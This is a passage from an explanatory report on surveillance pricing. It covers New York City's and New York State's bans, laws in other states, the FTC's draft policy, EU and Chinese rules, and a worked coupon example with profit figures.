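The same duty applies to businesses that use surveillance pricing, even though the law bans it, and a company breaking the law has little reason to answer honestly.

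#### Fines and the mayor's decision

The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection can fine a business up to \$1,000 for each violation. Kim (2026), in *NYC Council passes ban on 'surveillance pricing' that relies on personal data*, reports that the fine applies to each transaction, so a large retailer's fines could add up quickly. A business with fewer than 15 locations nationwide that trades mainly from physical premises in the city can avoid a fine for a first violation if it corrects the problem and gives full refunds within 30 days of being notified.

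The department's commissioner, Samuel Levine, supported the bill but asked the council in June to let customers sue (*Testimony of Commissioner Samuel A.A. Levine*, 2026). He also wanted companies to use data collected for discounts only for those discounts, so they couldn't use it to raise other customers' prices or sell it to data brokers. The council left enforcement to his department.

On 4 December 2026, intro.nyc's *NYC Council Introduction 891* (2026) still listed the bill as awaiting the mayor's signature. Mayor Zohran Mamdani had welcomed its passage but hadn't said whether he would sign it, according to The Chief's *Council bans companies from pricing based on personal data* (2026). Under the city's charter, a bill becomes law if the mayor neither signs nor vetoes it within 30 days. The bill's 44 votes are more than the council needs to override a veto. The ban takes effect a year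 after the bill becomes law, so it will probably start in December 2027.

### Bans in other places

New York State's legislature passed its own ban, the One Fair Price Act, in June 2026. Governor Kathy Hochul had still not signed it in mid-November, and Smalley reports that its supporters feared she would weaken the wording. The state bill also bans companies from collecting, sharing or selling personal data to enable surveillance pricing, according to Loeb & Loeb's *One Fair Price Act* (2026).

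| | State disclosure law | State bill | City bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status | In force since November 2025 | Passed in June 2026, unsigned in mid-November | Passed in November 2026, unsigned on 4 December |
| Personalised prices | Legal with a notice | Banned | Banned |
| Personalised discounts | Legal with a notice | Legal if the company discloses who qualifies and offers the discount to all of them | Legal for disclosed loyalty tiers and for a status that customers volunteer |
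| Enforcement | Attorney general | Attorney general | City department |
| Maximum penalty | \$1,000 per violation | \$5,000, rising to \$20,000 | \$1,000 per violation |

The information on the state bill's penalties comes from Loeb & Loeb. Retail Insight Network reports that the bill would also let the attorney general seek compensation for customers and require businesses to disclose when automatically set prices change more than once in 24 hours.

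Maryland and Connecticut passed bans on personalised pricing earlier in 2026, according to Consumer Reports' *New York legislature passes key bill to curb personalized pricing* (2026). New Jersey has since passed one too, and Seattle's ban became law in October.

These laws don't all cover the same businesses. The privacy group EPIC describes New Jersey's law as a ban for groceries and Maryland's bill as a ban in grocery stores, in accounts linked from its article *New York City Becomes the Latest City to Ban Surveillance Pricing*. Customers in New Jersey can sue.

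Connecticut's ban explicitly covers prices and discounts for groups as well as individuals. InfoLawGroup's *Making Sense of New Surveillance, Dynamic, and Algorithmic Pricing Laws* explains that a loyalty discount is outside the law if every member joined voluntarily and gets the same offer, but that the law applies if the shop uses data to vary offers between members. A retailer may be able to avoid the ban by publishing the discount and who qualifies for it.

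California also considered a ban. In June, Schwartz (2026) supported the bill in *Yes to California's Bill to Ban Surveillance Pricing*, written for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group. In November, neither Smalley nor EPIC counted California among the places with a ban.

### A coupon for customers who may leave

Suppose an online shop sells a coffee grinder for \$100. It uses k-means to group 1,000 New York customers by how recently they ordered, how often they order and how much they spend (RFM). In one cluster of 200 customers, orders are declining. The shop predicts that these customers will leave and emails each of them a \$10 coupon.

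The coupon seems to be surveillance pricing under the city's bill, because k-means is an algorithm, the purchase records are linked to customers' accounts, and the shop offers the same grinder for \$90 to some people and \$100 to others. It makes no difference that the shop never set a price for any one person.

A legal guide on LexBlog suggests that some companies may move from individual prices to offers for larger groups to reduce their risk under the state's disclosure law. This is unlikely to help a company under a ban on personalised prices if it uses personal data to assign customers to groups.

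The shop's best defence would be the exception for loyalty schemes. The exception would apply only if all 1,000 customers had joined a scheme voluntarily and the shop based its prediction only on their purchases, not on pages viewed or emails opened. The city's department might also doubt that the coupon creates a loyalty "tier", since the offer rewards people for buying less.

The shop would also have to disclose the offer clearly. It could easily tell members that anyone who hasn't ordered for 90 days gets \$10 off, although some customers would then wait 90 days to get the discount. Members wouldn't understand an offer to "everyone in cluster 4", and a customer's cluster can change because of another customer's record. The Portuguese health insurer that turned its clusters into yes-or-no rules would find disclosure much easier.

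If 70 people used an illegal coupon and the department counted each sale as a violation, the shop could face fines of up to \$70,000 for discounts worth \$700, so a lawyer might well advise it to drop the coupon.

### Whether bans end useful discounts

The business group Partnership for New York City warned in its *Partnership Testimony on Surveillance Pricing* (2026) that the city bill, as introduced, would outlaw "we miss you" offers to lapsed customers. It expected businesses facing different city and state rules to stop offering New York customers any prices or discounts based on data.

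The Business Council (2026), which lobbies for employers in New York State, gives the example of a shopper who leaves a winter coat in an online basket. The retailer tells her the price has dropped and offers another 10% off. The group says the state bill would ban this offer because an algorithm uses her browsing to lower her price. A shopper who received this discount would be unlikely to feel exploited.

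CCIA's *One Fair Price Act Trades Coalition Letter* (2026) asks Hochul to exempt discounts entirely, and says another Democratic governor rejected a similar bill because it would do consumers more harm than good. In The American Prospect's *New York City Wants to End Surveillance Pricing* (2026), Matt Henning of Tech:NYC, whose members include Amazon and Instacart, says companies exposed to lawsuits would "err on the side of caution" and not offer loyalty discounts.

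Consumer groups reply that a full exemption for discounts would let companies raise the normal price and then discount it selectively. Mayu Tobin-Miyaji, a law fellow at EPIC, called such an exemption a possible "Trojan horse" for general price rises. She also said it would push every customer to join loyalty schemes and give up data that companies could sell.

The coffee-grinder example shows how both sides could be right. Suppose each grinder costs the shop \$60 and the number of buyers depends on the price as follows.

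| Price | Buyers among 800 loyal customers | Buyers among 200 likely to leave | Total profit at one price |
|---|---|---|---|
| \$90 | 500 | 70 | \$17,100 |
| \$100 | 480 | 40 | \$20,800 |
| \$110 | 400 | 10 | \$20,500 |

If the shop has to charge everyone the same price, it will choose \$100. If it keeps that price and sends a \$10 coupon to the 200, its profit rises to \$21,300. Loyal customers pay no more than before, 40 people save \$10, and 30 others buy a grinder they would have gone without, so banning the coupon would not help any customer.

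The shop can earn even more, \$22,100, by raising its normal price to \$110 and sending a \$20 coupon to the 200 people likely to leave, who still pay \$90. Four hundred loyal customers now pay \$10 more than they would at a single price, and another 80 no longer buy. Without the coupon, the shop wouldn't raise its price to \$110, because it would lose too many of the 200.

The effect of a ban depends on what the normal price would be if the company couldn't target its discounts. A shop that sends an occasional voucher may well leave its normal price alone, but one that gives most customers a personal discount has probably set its normal price with those discounts in mind. The ZipRecruiter results likewise looked good or bad for customers depending on which single price Dubé and Misra used for comparison.

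An alternative definition from The Business Council (2026) would cover only individual price increases above a baseline. This would allow the coupon for the winter coat, but also the second version of the grinder offer, since the shop could call \$110 its baseline. It also covers only prices for "a specific consumer", so a company might argue that it doesn't apply to a whole cluster.

Allowing disclosed discounts with simple rules, as the city does, seems better than exempting everything a company calls a discount. A company can still raise its normal price, but customers can at least see how to qualify for the lower one. The drawback is that some harmless offers, probably including the one for the coat, will become illegal or too risky to make.

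### The FTC's policy on undisclosed prices

The FTC has no general power to ban personalised prices, so its policy relies mainly on disclosure. In January 2025 its staff published their first findings on the suppliers of pricing tools. In one of their hypothetical cases, a pharmacy sends discount codes to customers it may be losing, which closely resembles the coffee-grinder coupon. The staff studied suppliers, so their findings showed what the tools could do but not what shops had charged.

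On 19 August 2026 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) proposed a policy statement on how it would apply existing law. *New York City's surveillance pricing ban bill and the FTC's draft policy* summarises the draft, which is based on Section 5 of the FTC Act and is not a new rule. Section 5 prohibits unfair or deceptive business practices.

Under the draft, a company that doesn't disclose a personalised price is likely to break the law if consumers reasonably expect that the price won't vary with their personal data. Where consumers expect this, the company should tell them clearly that the price is personalised, what the personalisation is based on, and which types of data it used. Calling the price "exclusive" would probably be misleading, but explaining that the company estimated it from purchases on the same logged-in account might be enough.

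The draft's examples involve people who have little choice:

- A food-delivery company charges more to customers whose data suggests that they are unlikely or unable to leave home.
- A grocery chain charges a delivery customer more for milk because several children live in the household.
- A ride-hailing company charges more for a trip to a medical facility when data suggests an emergency.

Most people would resent these prices, but disclosure is a weak remedy for them. Someone in a medical emergency won't have time to compare apps, even if a notice tells her she is paying extra. In a footnote, the FTC declines for now to say whether a fully disclosed personalised price can still be unfair. In *5 Ways the FTC Can Protect Americans From AI-Fueled Surveillance Pricing* (2026), the think tank Center for American Progress calls on the agency to limit harmful uses of personal data as well.

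It is also unclear whether companies would have to disclose discounts. The Future of Privacy Forum, a data-protection non-profit, asked the FTC whether all undisclosed personalised prices are deceptive or only higher ones. It suggested comparing each price with the retailer's real internal baseline. In the coffee-grinder example, that test might catch a shop that advertised \$110 but used \$100 in its own plans, though not one that had raised its real baseline to \$110.

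The comment period closed in September, and the FTC had published no final version by 14 November.

In October the agency ordered nine food-delivery, airline, ride-hailing and retail companies to explain how they use personal data to set prices and workers' pay. Smalley names Uber, DoorDash, Walmart and Target among them. These orders could reveal more than the earlier study, because companies that sell directly to the public know what they charged and to whom. Retail analyst Neil Saunders cautioned in Marketplace's *Why bans on surveillance pricing are gaining traction* (2026) that some of the practices under investigation may be legitimate, such as raising ride prices when drivers are scarce.

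### Notices in the EU and limits in China

Since May 2022, the EU's Consumer Rights Directive has required businesses selling online to tell customers before they buy if the price was personalised by automated decision-making. The rule doesn't require businesses to say whether the price is higher than normal or which data they used, and it doesn't cover prices that simply follow demand. Since June 2026, a similar duty has applied to financial services sold at a distance, including insurance.

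National authorities enforce the directive. When they act together against a violation that affects several countries, the maximum fine must be at least 4% of the company's turnover in those countries. For a large retailer, that is far more than a single \$1,000 fine in New York, though New York's fines can add up with each sale.

The European Commission has also been preparing a Digital Fairness Act, which could add rules on personalised prices. The Commission's work programme scheduled a proposal for the last quarter of 2026. The European Parliament and national governments would then have to agree on a text, so the act is unlikely to change what shops are allowed to do for some time.

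China has rules aimed at companies that charge regular customers more, a practice known there as "using big data to kill the familiar". Its Personal Information Protection Law, in force since November 2021, bans unreasonable price differences when a company makes automated decisions using personal data. Rules on recommendation algorithms, in force since March 2022, also ban unreasonable price differences based on a consumer's preferences and shopping habits. In July 2024, consumer protection regulations added a ban on charging people different prices on the same terms without their knowledge.

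These rules address the complaint about loyalty more directly than New York's do, but much depends on what counts as "unreasonable". China's 2021 competition guidelines for online platforms give some indication, though they concern dominant companies. They list as possible justifications discounts for new users that last only for a reasonable period and random offers made under fair rules. Discounts for new users still leave existing customers paying more, so the Chinese approach is closer to the Irish insurance rule, which allows a cheap first year, than to the British one.

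### How common the practice is

Lawmakers have acted on limited evidence. Smalley notes that there is little public proof that grocers, airlines and ride-hailing companies widely use personalised prices, though many people believe they do. Saunders doesn't think the practice is very widespread among mainstream retailers, although he expects AI and online shopping to make it easier. In June, the New York City Council described its bills as protection "before these practices become widespread".

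One of the council's main examples is also weaker than it sounds, because accounts differ on where Target showed lower prices. In an investigation the council cited, the price of a television in Target's app rose from \$499.99 to \$599.99 when a customer pulled into the shop's car park. Kim instead reports that the lower price appeared inside the shop and the higher one in the car park. Smalley describes a lawsuit that accused Target of showing lower prices in the car park than in the shop. Target settled that case for \$5 million in 2022.

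All three accounts suggest that the app used the customer's location. But a retailer that charges less online than in its shops could produce the same change by switching the app from the online price to the shop price. That could mislead someone who had driven to the shop for the cheaper television, even if the app had not estimated how much that person would pay.

The evidence for the other examples has similar gaps. The council cited a whistleblower who said a ride-hailing app charged people more when their phone batteries were low. If true, that would be a clear case of exploiting need, but the claim rests on one person's account. A San Francisco news outlet found that hotel websites quoted lower prices for the same New York rooms when its reporter's browser appeared to be in Phoenix or the Midwest. This is good evidence that location affected the quotes, but the reporter couldn't tell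 why.

Instacart's tests are much better evidence that shoppers saw different prices at the same time. But those prices were apparently assigned at random, so a ban on using personal data to set prices might not cover the best-documented case. A rule requiring a shop to charge everyone the same price at any given time would cover it, but would also end experiments that use no personal data.

Shoppers can't easily fill these gaps because they see only their own price. The city's procedure for asking which data a company used could help, but each answer would go to one customer. A consumer group would have to collect many answers to find out whether people who buy every month pay more than people who are about to leave.
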